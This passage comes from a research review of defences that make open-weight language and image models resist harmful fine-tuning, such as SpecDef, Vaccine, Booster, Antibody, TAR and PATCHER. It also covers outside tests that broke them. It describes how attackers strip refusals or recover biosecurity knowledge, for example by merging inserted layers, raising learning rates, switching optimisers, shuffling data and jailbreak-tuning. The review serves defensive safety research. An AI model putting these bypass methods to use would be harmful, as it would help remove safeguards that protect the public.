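The erased model produced more than zero before anyone attacked it, so the fine-tuning had probably damaged it so badly that it no longer drew recognisable people. Rosati and colleagues count such a collapse as a successful defence, following earlier work on models designed to fail under harmful training. A collapsed model is of no use to an attacker, but the attacker still has the downloaded file, has lost only ten or so training steps, and can start again with different settings. Collapse therefore protects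 the model only if it happens under every way of training that the attacker has the resources to try.

### How an attacker can undo SpecDef

SpecDef's simplest weakness is that an attacker can see the inserted layers, multiply each one by the layer before it, and recover the original matrix without any training or extra parameters. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this. They did not try to hide the layers, because their linear-cost limit applies even to a well-hidden version.

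An attacker could also freeze both layers in each pair and train only the rest of the model. Each pair still computes exactly what the original layer did, so the loss is the same as before, and in exact arithmetic this training would be no slower than on an unprotected model.

Rosati and colleagues tested the more general attack behind the linear-cost limit, which spreads one very large singular value over extra layers and would also work if an attacker could not merge the layers. After they deformed a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one extra layer was enough to restore relearning for an $\alpha$ of 100,000, two for a million and three for a billion.

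Deforming every layer makes this attack need more memory and computation, because moderate values in many layers multiply together. Rosati and colleagues tried it on SmolLM2-360M, a small chat model whose refusals disappeared within ten fine-tuning steps when undefended. SpecDef more than doubled the number of parameters. Undoing it then required increasing the model's size by a further factor of about four when $\alpha$ was 100,000, six when it was a million and ten when it was ten million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 GB and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. At that speed, a hundred steps take under 13 minutes. The same growth would be much harder to handle for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but the defender also has to distribute and run a larger model.

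Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish safety from security. SpecDef can stop someone from removing a model's refusals by accident, or by running a standard script without knowing the defence is there. It offers little protection against someone who inspects the model's structure and wants to get past the defence.

Even for accidental damage, SpecDef has a serious drawback. It makes the model diverge on any data, so a hospital adapting it to medical notes would fail just as an attacker would. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* treats trainability as optional, so this does not disqualify SpecDef under its scheme. But immunisation in the fuller sense also requires harmless fine-tuning to work, and SpecDef blocks all training. Rosati and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that later methods could tie the deformation to particular kinds of data. That would bring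 back the problem of making one task hard to learn without making the others hard too, which the condition-number method was designed to solve.

### CLAMP and the search for lasting protection

BECON shapes the loss around the released weights, and its protection fades as training continues. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* argues that condition-number regularisers in general have a similar weakness, because nothing guarantees that their protection will last once fine-tuning is under way. The paper instead proposes building a trap into the loss, so that harmful training settles where the model still performs badly on the harmful task. The method does this by limiting how far the harmful loss can fall over several steps, not just one.

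In *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, Sarker, Hakim and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier defences simulate short attacks or shape only the local landscape, while fine-tuning in practice takes thousands of updates. Their method, CLAMP, tries to make harmful training locally contractive.

A process is contractive if each step multiplies the distance between nearby points by at most some fixed factor below 1. If that factor is 0.9, each step of a repeated update is at most nine tenths as long as the one before. A run whose first step has length 0.01 can then never move further than $0.01/(1-0.9) = 0.1$ from its starting point. If every harmful solution is further away than that, the attacker cannot reach one.

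This would be much stronger protection than a delay, but it holds only while training stays in the region where the updates contract. It also depends on the update rule. For example, each step of gradient descent on the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ multiplies the distance between two points by 0.9 with a learning rate of 0.1, but doubles it with a learning rate of 3. An attacker who changes the learning rate, the optimiser or the data is running a different process from the one the defender made contractive.

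CLAMP applies the same procedure to image generators, image classifiers and language models. Sarker and colleagues also extended IMMA's gap ratio to classifiers and language models, which allows a comparison across all three. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, co-written by one of CLAMP's developers, found that CLAMP's protection weakened substantially when attackers departed from the setup the defender had assumed.

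## Defences designed for language models, as tested by their authors

Researchers tried immunisation on a language model before they tried it on image generators. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) appeared a year before IMMA. Most later chatbot defences belong to a separate line of work, with its own datasets and measures of success.

### Self-destructing models

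Henderson and colleagues wanted a model that performs well on the tasks its developer wants but is no better a starting point for harmful fine-tuning than a randomly initialised network. SOPHON set much the same standard for image models two years later.

Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), repeats four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the harmful task for several steps.
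2. Measure the harmful loss after each step.
3. Change the original weights to raise that loss and to lower the loss on the wanted task.
4. Improve the simulated attacker's final layer and learning rate, so that the next attack is stronger.

On a task with two possible answers, a model can reach a high loss by always giving the wrong one, but an attacker could then recover the right answers just by reversing the model's outputs. MLAC therefore applies the best available linear correction to the simulated attacker's outputs before measuring the loss.

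The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The wanted task was to identify a person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a random network exceeded 90% accuracy on gender after ten examples. The attacker ran 50 fine-tuning trials with different learning rates, batch sizes, training lengths and frozen layers, then chose the best settings using the test data, which made the attack stronger than a real one.

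At every dataset size, the protected model learned to identify gender about as badly as a random network. Sixteen simulated fine-tuning steps per round were enough, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000. An older method, which removes information about gender without simulating fine-tuning, made no difference.

The two tasks use the same biographies and differ only in their labels. In the linear theory of Zheng and colleagues, such tasks always have the same condition number, so no feature extractor could slow training on one without slowing training on the other. MLAC did this in a non-linear network, which suggests that the linear theory underestimates how far tasks with the same inputs can be separated.

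The result is limited evidence about chatbots, because the experiment covered one tiny model, one pair of tasks and attackers with little data. MLAC also trained the model directly on the profession task, so its good performance there doesn't show that it could learn a new harmless task. Henderson and colleagues left that question to later work. Their attacker also wanted to teach the model a skill, so the experiment is more like those on image classifiers than an attempt to remove a chatbot's refusals.

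### The usual test for chatbots

Most later papers use some version of the service attack that Nguyen and colleagues ran on BECON, with LoRA and often a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The models usually have seven to nine billion parameters, and are often Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B or Gemma-2-9B.

The harmful data nearly always come from BeaverTails. In many papers, this project supplies the defender's and the attacker's harmful examples, the evaluation questions and the moderation model that scores the answers. A low harmful score in these papers therefore shows resistance to a kind of attack that the defender has already seen, as judged by a model built for the same data.

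A more serious problem with some earlier results is overlap between the defence and attack data. *Antibody* reports such overlap in the BeaverTails subsets used by RepNoise and Booster. A defence that has already trained on some of the attacker's examples will appear more effective than it is. *Antibody* built separate sets of 4,972 examples for the defence and 4,986 for the attack, with 699 questions for evaluation.

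Vaccine, Booster, RepNoise and TAR date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest, as baselines for newer defences.

### Vaccine

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) began by measuring how fine-tuning on partly harmful data changed a model's internal representations of its safety-training examples. The representations moved further when more of the data was harmful. The researchers called this harmful embedding drift and concluded that it causes the loss of refusals. Their evidence is that drift and the loss of refusals increase together, which suggests a causal link but doesn't establish one.

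Vaccine trains the model to refuse even when something disturbs its representations:

$$\min_{w}\; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho}\; L_{\text{align}}(w, \epsilon)$$

Here $L_{\text{align}}$ is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests, $\epsilon$ is a shift added to the output of every layer, and $\rho$ limits the total size of that shift. Each training step runs the model twice. The first pass finds the shift that most increases the loss, and the second updates the weights with that shift applied. This doubles the training time, but the defender does not need harmful answers to train on.

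The main test fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, mostly from the film-review task SST2. The table shows the harmful score by the share of harmful examples, in per cent.

| Share of harmful examples | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 48.6 | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| Vaccine | 42.4 | 42.2 | 42.8 | 48.2 | 56.6 |

Vaccine's score is lower than that of ordinary safety training throughout, but both models gave harmful answers to more than 40% of the test questions even when the customer's file contained nothing harmful. Much of Vaccine's advantage was already present before any attack. As the harmful share of the file rises from 0 to 5%, Vaccine's score barely changes, while that of ordinary safety training rises by four points. From 0 to 20%, Vaccine's score rises by 14.2 points and that of ordinary safety training by 11.4. The method seems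 to have resisted small amounts of harmful data but not large ones.

The direction of the shift mattered. When Huang and colleagues used random noise instead of the worst-case shift, no noise level beat Vaccine on both safety and accuracy. Larger shifts gave more protection but reduced accuracy on the customer's task. Raising $\rho$ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 54.4% to 44.2% and accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%.

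### Booster

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Booster* that safe answers alone may not give the defender enough information, so they added harmful ones. They first compared two fine-tuning runs on Llama-2-7B. Training on purely harmful data quickly lowered the loss on harmful answers, including answers the model had not seen, while training on film reviews slightly raised that loss. They concluded that a defence should limit how much each training step on harmful data can lower the loss on harmful answers.

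If $f$ is the loss on safe answers and $h$ the loss on harmful ones, Booster minimises

$$f(w) + \lambda\left(h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right)$$

The term in brackets is the gain from one harmful step of length $\alpha$. BECON's plateau term has the same form but gives more weight to the examples that respond most.

Like BECON, Booster avoids the Hessian by replacing this term's exact gradient with the difference between the harmful gradients before and after the step. For a small step, this difference is approximately $\alpha$ times the gradient of $\|\nabla h(w)\|$, so using it in gradient descent still makes the harmful gradient smaller. Computing the difference takes two extra passes through the model per training step.

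Booster trained the model on 5,000 safe and 5,000 harmful answers. In its developers' tests, its average harmful score was up to 17.26 points lower than Vaccine's and up to 20.08 points lower than RepNoise's, with similar accuracy on the customers' tasks. The attack's harmful examples came from the same source as the defender's, so these results are among those that the overlap between datasets may have made look better.

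Booster also guards against only a single step, while an attack in the usual test takes more than a thousand.

### Antibody

*Antibody*, from March 2026, builds on Booster and adds a defence during the customer's fine-tuning run. Before release, it flattens the harmful loss with Booster's penalty, but adjusts the penalty's strength at every step. It applies little or no penalty if ordinary safety training is already flattening the harmful loss, and otherwise applies just enough to guarantee some flattening. Giving Booster the same adjustable strength lowered its harmful score on the news-sorting task AGNEWS from 15.88% to 8.97%.

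During fine-tuning, Antibody uses the model's own safety training to decide which examples to learn from. For each request $x_i$ with answer $y_i$, it compares how likely the model is to give that answer and how likely it is to give a standard refusal $y_r$:

$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The weight $w_i$ sets how much the example counts in its batch, and $\tau$ is 1 in the experiments. In a batch with three harmless examples at $r = 2$ and one harmful example at $r = -3$, the harmful example gets about 0.2% of the total weight and each harmless one gets about a third.

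This works only while the model still prefers to refuse. Antibody therefore has a third component, applied before release, that simulates a harmful fine-tuning step and trains the model to refuse after that step too.

The table shows harmful scores on Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on a dataset that was 20% harmful. AlpacaEval is a set of general instructions.

| | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
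|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 36.29 | 34.57 | 23.94 | 39.48 |
| Antibody | 1.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 24.18 |

The first three results are very good, and accuracy on those tasks was higher than with ordinary safety training. When the attack ran for 100 epochs instead of 20, the harmful score on the maths task GSM8K still stayed below 10%, though it climbed once the learning rate reached $10^{-4}$.

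AlpacaEval is the exception, though this result is less certain because those attacks ran for 100 epochs and the paper reports a single run. A plausible reason is that general instructions look more like harmful questions than film reviews or maths problems do, which could make them harder to separate from harmful questions. Most papers in this field rely on narrow tasks, so they may overstate how well their defences would work for a customer who wants a general assistant.

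Much of Antibody's protection depends on the provider running the training. On GSM8K, flattening alone reduced the harmful score from 23.94% to 13.02%. Adding the example weighting lowered it to 4.44%, and adding the extra refusal training lowered it to 1.24%. Someone who downloads the model can train it with an ordinary script that omits the weighting, and the refusal training doesn't make up for that loss. Adding refusal training to Booster without the weighting lowered the harmful score from 9.06% to 5.34% with 1,000 examples, but raised it from 44.49% to 48.45% with 2,500. BECON, which some of the same researchers published later in 2026, had a harmful score of 3.72% in the same GSM8K test without changing the customer's training run.

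Antibody may also fail to down-weight harmful training examples that aren't explicitly toxic. In the researchers' test, it gave low weights to 100 explicitly harmful examples from Qi and colleagues. But Qi and colleagues also removed refusals by fine-tuning on ten examples with no explicitly toxic content. A model is unlikely to refuse such examples, so Antibody would probably give them normal weights.

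### Simulating longer attacks: TAR and PATCHER

TAR (2024) applies MLAC's approach to modern chatbots. An inner loop simulates fine-tuning attacks, and an outer loop changes the released weights so that the loss on harmful data stays high after those attacks. Its published recipe for protecting refusals simulates 64-step attacks and uses three attackers with different learning rates. Each outer step needs a new simulated attack, so longer simulations quickly require too much compute.

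PATCHER, which *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced in June 2026, reduces this cost by using each simulated attack many times. It works in rounds:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the current model $\theta$ on harmful data for 300 steps.
2. Record the total change in the weights, $\delta$.
3. Train the model for 1,000 steps to refuse harmful requests both at its current weights and with $\delta$ added to them.

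Over 15 rounds, this takes 4,500 steps of simulated attack. Running a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would take 4.5 million. IMMA instead saves computation by continuing each simulated attack from where the last one stopped.

IMMA and SOPHON raise the harmful loss after an attack, which can make training unstable, as SOPHON's developers found. PATCHER instead lowers the loss on refusals, which cannot fall below zero. The harmful loss during simulated attacks still rose, although the method does not optimise for this.

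The paper supports longer simulations with a bound. The defender follows an estimate of the gradient that would best prepare the model for the real attack, and for a small learning rate $\eta$ the relative error of this estimate is at most about

$$\eta\,\beta_H N + \eta\,\beta_R\,G\,(N - n)$$

where $N$ and $n$ are the numbers of steps in the real and simulated attacks, $\beta_H$ and $\beta_R$ limit the curvature of the harmful and refusal losses, and $G$ limits how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the refusal gradient. Simulating a longer attack shrinks the second part. The first part remains even when the two lengths match. For a real attack of 2,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, it reaches 1 when $\beta_H$ is 50, and an estimate with an error that large may not point in a useful direction. The bound also assumes that the attacker uses the same data and learning rate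 as the simulation. It explains why longer simulations should help, but doesn't guarantee protection.

In experiments, simulated attacks of 50 steps gave little protection. Protection increased quickly as the attacks were lengthened to 300 steps, then levelled off. The defence was weaker when each simulated attack was reused for longer. With a new attack every 200 defence steps, 8.8% of the attacker's requests from the AdvBench test set succeeded, compared with 18.2% with a new attack every 1,000 steps.

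### How well PATCHER withstood full fine-tuning

Unlike most work on chatbots, the main tests let the attacker update every parameter. The attacker trained for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. The table shows the attack success rate after ordinary safety training and after PATCHER. The rate is the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that the language model Qwen3-Max, acting as judge, gave the worst of five safety ratings.

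| Model | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.0 → 18.2 | 38.8 → 18.1 | 58.6 → 26.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2 → 33.1 | 39.7 → 20.4 | 67.2 → 31.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.7 → 56.4 | 48.3 → 26.0 | 91.3 → 55.5 |

PATCHER reduced the attack success rate in every case, but attacks on the largest model still succeeded on more than half the prompts in two of the three test sets. It also helped less against unfamiliar data. When the harmful examples for the 1.5-billion-parameter model came from the Toxic-DPO dataset, the success rate on AdvBench fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%.

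The size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. With Qwen3-Max as the judge, the smallest model's rate of harmful answers, averaged over the three test sets, was 51% after ordinary safety training and 21% after PATCHER, a difference of 30 points. When PATCHER's developers repeated the evaluation with four other judges, PATCHER still did best, but its lead over ordinary safety training was only 3.3 to 5.7 points. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the averages were 21.6% and 16.9%. The developers also had a person label a sample of answers, and found that about a fifth to a quarter of those Qwen3-Max had labelled harmful were not. PATCHER seems to work better than ordinary safety training, but the headline reductions of more than half don't seem reliable.

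The PATCHER paper also reports attacks that PATCHER had not been trained against, which few earlier papers tested as thoroughly. The RMSProp optimiser raised the average attack success rate to 44.9%, while Muon lowered it to 4.0%. Direct preference optimisation, which rewards harmful answers while penalising refusals, raised it above 40%. Against LoRA at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, PATCHER did about as well as ordinary safety training. At $5\times10^{-5}$ it did better than the other defences, but the attack success rate still passed 60%. The same fivefold increase in the learning rate defeated BECON in its open-weight tests.

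Harmless fine-tuning mostly still worked, except with LoRA, the method most people with small budgets use. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the protected model reached 16.6% to 20.0% on the maths problems with LoRA, compared with 29.6% with full fine-tuning. The developers suggest that a model trained to ignore small changes to its weights may not learn much from the limited changes LoRA can make.

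The PATCHER experiments included TAR, which did worse than ordinary safety training on the two smaller models. This is weak evidence about TAR, because the researchers cut its training to 250 outer steps to match the other methods' budgets. For Llama-3-8B, they used the model released by TAR's developers. That model beat ordinary safety training on two of the three test sets, with a success rate of 80.8% on AdvBench, but did much worse than PATCHER.

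### Removing knowledge or destroying the model

Other defences try to leave an attacker with nothing useful to recover. RepNoise (2024), by several of the researchers who set out the four conditions for immunisation, introduced representation noising, which GIFT later used for image generators. RepNoise applies the technique to harmful questions paired with harmful answers. Its main weakness, as Huang and colleagues point out, is that harmful fine-tuning can sometimes restore the representations' structure.

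It is hard to tell whether this kind of training removes knowledge or only hides it. Nguyen and colleagues cite unlearning research in which many methods mostly suppressed access to the targeted knowledge but left it in the weights. Fine-tuning can then easily bring it back.

CTRAP (2025) is designed so that an attacker who succeeds in changing the model also makes it useless. According to *Antibody*, CTRAP simulates a harmful fine-tuning step during safety training and trains the model to answer ordinary requests with a fixed string, such as "error error", after that step. The released model behaves normally, but harmful fine-tuning should push its weights towards this failure.

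CTRAP is meant to make a model collapse only when it is fine-tuned on harmful data, unlike SpecDef, which does so whatever the data. Harmless fine-tuning should therefore still be possible. In a fine-tuning service, though, an honest customer that overlooked a few harmful examples in its file might get back a broken model. As with SpecDef, an attacker who has the weights can start again from the original download.

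Filtering the pretraining data avoids the question of hidden knowledge, because the model never learns the material. *Antibody* cites *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which found that removing dangerous and dual-use knowledge from the pretraining data can make a model far more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. The other defences try to stop an attacker from quickly restoring something the model once knew. After filtering, the attacker has to supply the missing material and teach it from the start.

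With filtering, the developer has to choose what to leave out before the most expensive part of training and cannot apply the method to an existing model. Filtering also withholds the knowledge from legitimate researchers and does little about harms that need no special knowledge, such as abusive messages.

### Relatives among the image defences

Several of these methods have a counterpart in the image work, although the two groups of researchers often arrived at the same idea separately.

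| Language-model defence | Nearest image relative | Shared idea |
|---|---|---|
| MLAC, TAR, PATCHER | IMMA, SOPHON | Simulate the attack during training |
| Booster, first stage of Antibody | Condition-number method | Shape the loss around the released weights |
| RepNoise | GIFT | Push representations of harmful content towards noise |
| CTRAP | SpecDef on Stable Diffusion | Make the model collapse under attack |
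| Vaccine | None close | – |
| Pretraining-data filtering | Concept erasure, loosely | Leave the model without the harmful knowledge |

Direct comparisons with defences adapted from image models are rare. The experiments on Vaccine, Antibody and PATCHER include only other language-model defences. The closest comparison is between Booster and the condition-number method, which *Antibody* and Nguyen and colleagues tested on Llama-2-7B under apparently identical conditions, since both papers report the same scores for ordinary safety training. Booster's harmful score on SST2 was 14.31%, compared with 38.57% for the condition-number method. Flattening the harmful loss therefore worked much better in this test than changing the condition number of the model's final features, but the comparison covers only one adaptation on one model.

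## Tests of these defences by other research groups

Defences against harmful fine-tuning have mostly done worse in other groups' tests than in their developers' own. Researchers have attacked the protected models that developers released, and have rebuilt the defences and applied them to new models. In most cases, fine-tuning brought back much of the harmful behaviour or knowledge. Some defences delayed this recovery, but usually by far less than their developers had reported.

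### Relearning at five learning rates

Rosati and colleagues compared ten earlier defences in the study that introduced SpecDef. They fine-tuned each protected model to recover biosecurity knowledge and counted the training steps it needed to answer 60% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. WMDP-Bio is a set of four-option questions used as a proxy for dangerous expertise.

The table shows averages over three runs for some of the models at five learning rates. Where a model had not reached 60% after 510 steps, it gives the model's score at that point.

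| Model | $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $8\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 93 steps | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM (unlearning only) | 120 steps | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | 47% after 510 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 31% after 510 | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | – | – | – | 48% after 510 | 126 |

RepNoise and five unlearning methods ended between 44% and 56% at the lowest learning rate. The undefended model scored 48% before any fine-tuning, so the defended models had recovered to about its original level. Only TAR stayed far below that level. Most of the defences seem to work at this learning rate because the models fail to reach 60%, but the undefended model started below 60% too.

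TAR's protection depended on the low learning rate. When the rate was five times as high, the model reached 60% in 126 steps, and at the highest rate it took 66 steps. These are still three to seven times as many steps as the undefended model needed at the same rates. However, GradDiff, an older and simpler unlearning method, lasted at least as long as TAR at the three middle rates, though its results varied widely between runs.

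These tests are only partly independent. Rosati also helped to develop RepNoise, and the study promoted SpecDef as a method that succeeds where earlier ones fail, so the researchers had little reason to tune the earlier defences carefully. Still, TAR's failure at ordinary learning rates is consistent with other groups' findings.

### A second look at data filtering

At the highest learning rate, the 6.9-billion-parameter model from *Deep Ignorance*, which was pretrained on filtered data, lasted about 126 steps, longer than any other earlier defence. It is not a Llama model, so its step counts are not directly comparable with the others. It also scored 41% before the attack, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The fairest comparison is with a model of the same design trained on unfiltered data.

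Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Filtering seemed to help against an ordinary attack. The unfiltered model took a median of 125 updates to reach 60% accuracy on its training questions, and the filtered model took 150. After 293 updates, the unfiltered model scored 60.0% on questions it had not trained on, and the filtered model scored 45.3%.

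Most of this advantage disappeared under a different version of the attack. The filtered model reached 69.3% on its training questions, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model in the ordinary attack. The researchers also made the unfiltered model slower to reach 60% than the filtered one, at a median of 225 updates, without removing any of its training data.

They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to fine-tuning, but their results don't quite establish this. On new questions, the filtered model still scored lower in the stronger attack, at 54.0% against 60.0%, although three runs are too few to be sure of a gap that size. The experiments also cover only one pair of models and a short attack. Still, they weaken Casper and colleagues' view, based on earlier evidence, that filtering gives durable protection.

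According to the paper's theory, filtering might fail because a model that contains no information about a particular harmful dataset can still learn it quickly. Harmless data may have taught the model related facts and useful general features. The researchers construct a simple model that holds no information about the harmful task's answers but learns the task in one training step. The example is artificial, but it rules out any general guarantee that a model will be slow to learn what it doesn't know.

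### IMMA on Stable Diffusion

Rosati and colleagues' LoRA attack on Stable Diffusion was also an outside test of IMMA. The protected model's pictures contained 63% less nudity than the original model's, compared with 80% less in Zheng and Yeh's test.

The difference seems to come from a stronger attack rather than a weaker defence. Without IMMA, the attacked model produced only 10% less nudity than the original in the second test, compared with 60% less in the first. IMMA therefore reduced nudity after the attack by about half in the first test and by 59% in the second, relative to the attacked model without it. The number of pictures containing any nudity also fell, from 119 to 62 out of 205.

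IMMA did worse at keeping an artistic style from coming back. The protected model relearned Van Gogh's style within ten epochs, as did a model that had the style erased but no IMMA protection. Neither the style result nor the nudity result is good enough for a developer who wants to keep a concept out of a released model, since the IMMA-protected model still produced about a third as much nudity after the attack as the original model.

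### TamperBench

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues released *TAMPERBENCH* in February 2026 to test many models under the same conditions. The benchmark covers 21 open-weight language models, most with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and nine kinds of tampering. Eight fine-tune the model on harmful or harmless data, and the ninth interferes with its internal activations while it is running.

For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. They accepted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, because fine-tuning can produce a model that complies with every request but is no longer much use. Without this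 limit, the most harmful settings for full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on prompts designed to override its refusals, had the highest average score, 0.84, and was the most effective attack on 14 of the models. Full fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so an attacker would gain little by using jailbreak-tuning instead. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, though less so.

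The rankings give little indication of what makes a model resistant. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters all averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across the malicious attacks. Qwen3 models that had been through instruction and safety training mostly ended up less harmful than their base versions, which had only been pretrained. The opposite happened with Llama 3, where the models with this extra training refused about as often as the base models after an attack but gave better answers when they complied. In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. After LoRA fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with eight billion parameters.

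Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the developers of different defences had released. The undefended version scored 0.88 under its worst attack, and TAR lowered this by 0.12, the largest improvement of the five. But the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of this loss came from wrong answers, though some came from failing to give answers in the required format.

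In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences themselves to three models. Booster and three others left the average score within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. T-Vaccine, which applies Vaccine's method to selected layers, and a defence called CTRL reduced the Llama models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro from around 40% to below 10%, but the attacked models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

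TamperBench measures how well refusals survive, so it doesn't show whether a defence can stop a model from acquiring new knowledge. The researchers used each defence's default settings in this experiment, and the damage to Llama suggests that some settings don't transfer well to a new model. Better settings might have produced better results, although TAR's own developers trained the TAR model that scored poorly on general ability.

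A smaller comparison found the same problem with TAR. In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps on data meant to restore biosecurity knowledge. Every 100 steps, they multiplied each model's error rate on WMDP-Bio by its average accuracy on three general tests, so a model needed both a high error rate and high general accuracy to score well. TAR came last, with an average error rate of 92% but an average general accuracy of only 14%. Random guessing on WMDP-Bio would give an error rate of 75%, so 92% suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer, which would explain at least part of its apparent safety.

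Two other defended models in that comparison scored 0.321 and 0.297, against 0.316 for an undefended Llama model. With 100 questions per test, differences this small are weak evidence that the models differ.

### Repeating the original attacks

These defences first appeared fragile when other researchers repeated attacks that the developers had already run. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested RepNoise and TAR, two of the best-known defences of 2024. They used the protected models that the developers had released, and mostly used the kinds of attack the defences were meant to withstand.

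RepNoise's developers reported that their defended model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their training program always presented the examples in the same order. Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. Qi, Wei and colleagues also replaced the developers' training program with a widely used one, and RepNoise then gave no clear protection.

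*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) made a stronger claim for TAR, presenting it as the first method to withstand its developers' red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to break a defence. According to Qi and colleagues, the paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000 training steps, based on 28 attacks. Its published abstract mentions only hundreds of steps.

Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated three of the 28 attacks, each with 1,000 steps. The developers had reported that two of them failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio to about 45%. Over five runs with different random seeds, each attack exceeded 60% at least once, which is close to the model's accuracy before unlearning. The developers' figures were within the range of the new results, so they were not false, but they came from too few runs of an experiment whose results vary with the random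 seed.

The total of 28 attacks is also a misleading measure of how widely the developers tested TAR, because 20 of them used the same dataset and differed only in settings such as the learning rate. One of the original attacks, which used LoRA, had already largely broken the defence, but the developers did not emphasise this. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that much of TAR's protection came from training becoming unstable in its first few steps. When they used a smoother training schedule, which the developers had not tried, the instability mostly disappeared and the model reliably recovered its knowledge.

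Neither defence had probably removed the harmful knowledge, either. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on data that contained none of the forbidden biology largely restored its accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Unrelated material could not have taught the models this knowledge, so it must still have been in the weights.

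Researchers raised the accuracy of an early version of the TAR model on WMDP-Bio from about 25% to above 45% without fine-tuning it. They put the questions into Llama's usual chat format instead of the standard question format, and read the answers from the full text of the model's replies. A later version did not have this weakness, but it was too cautious about harmless biology questions.

### Why protection wears off with longer training

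Qi, Wei and colleagues changed the details of an attack, whereas Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, kept them fixed and ran the attack for longer. They first reviewed 15 defences, including Vaccine, RepNoise, Booster and TAR, and found that each prepares the model for a limited kind of attacker. Some allow for only a limited shift in the weights or activations, and others simulate only a short attack. Two that the earlier comparisons left out, SDD and SEAM, try to make the model lose general ability as it learns from harmful data.

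Nothing maintains these properties after release. If the attacker keeps training, the weights can move out of the region that the defender prepared, and the harmful loss may then fall as usual. BECON's theory has the same gap. Zloczower and colleagues present the flat region as one possible explanation for how protection wears off, and do not claim to have established it for every defence.

The researchers tested six defences on four chat models with between seven and eight billion parameters. In each attack, they used LoRA to train a model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs (3,375 steps). They repeated the attacks at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs with a defence and 12 without. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT and general ability with 600 questions from four standard tests.

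In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The smallest increase was only 0.022, but the average was 0.372, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. The defences made almost no difference on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after three epochs, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

The table shows the change from release to the end of training in four runs at the highest learning rate.

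| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B | 0.013 → 0.393 | 45.1% → 53.7% |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | 0.028 → 0.521 | 57.4% → 50.1% |
| VAA, Qwen3-8B | ended at 0.241 after a peak of 0.363 | 45.5% → 25.5% |
| VAA, Zephyr-7B | never above 0.069 | 42.5% → 37.8% |

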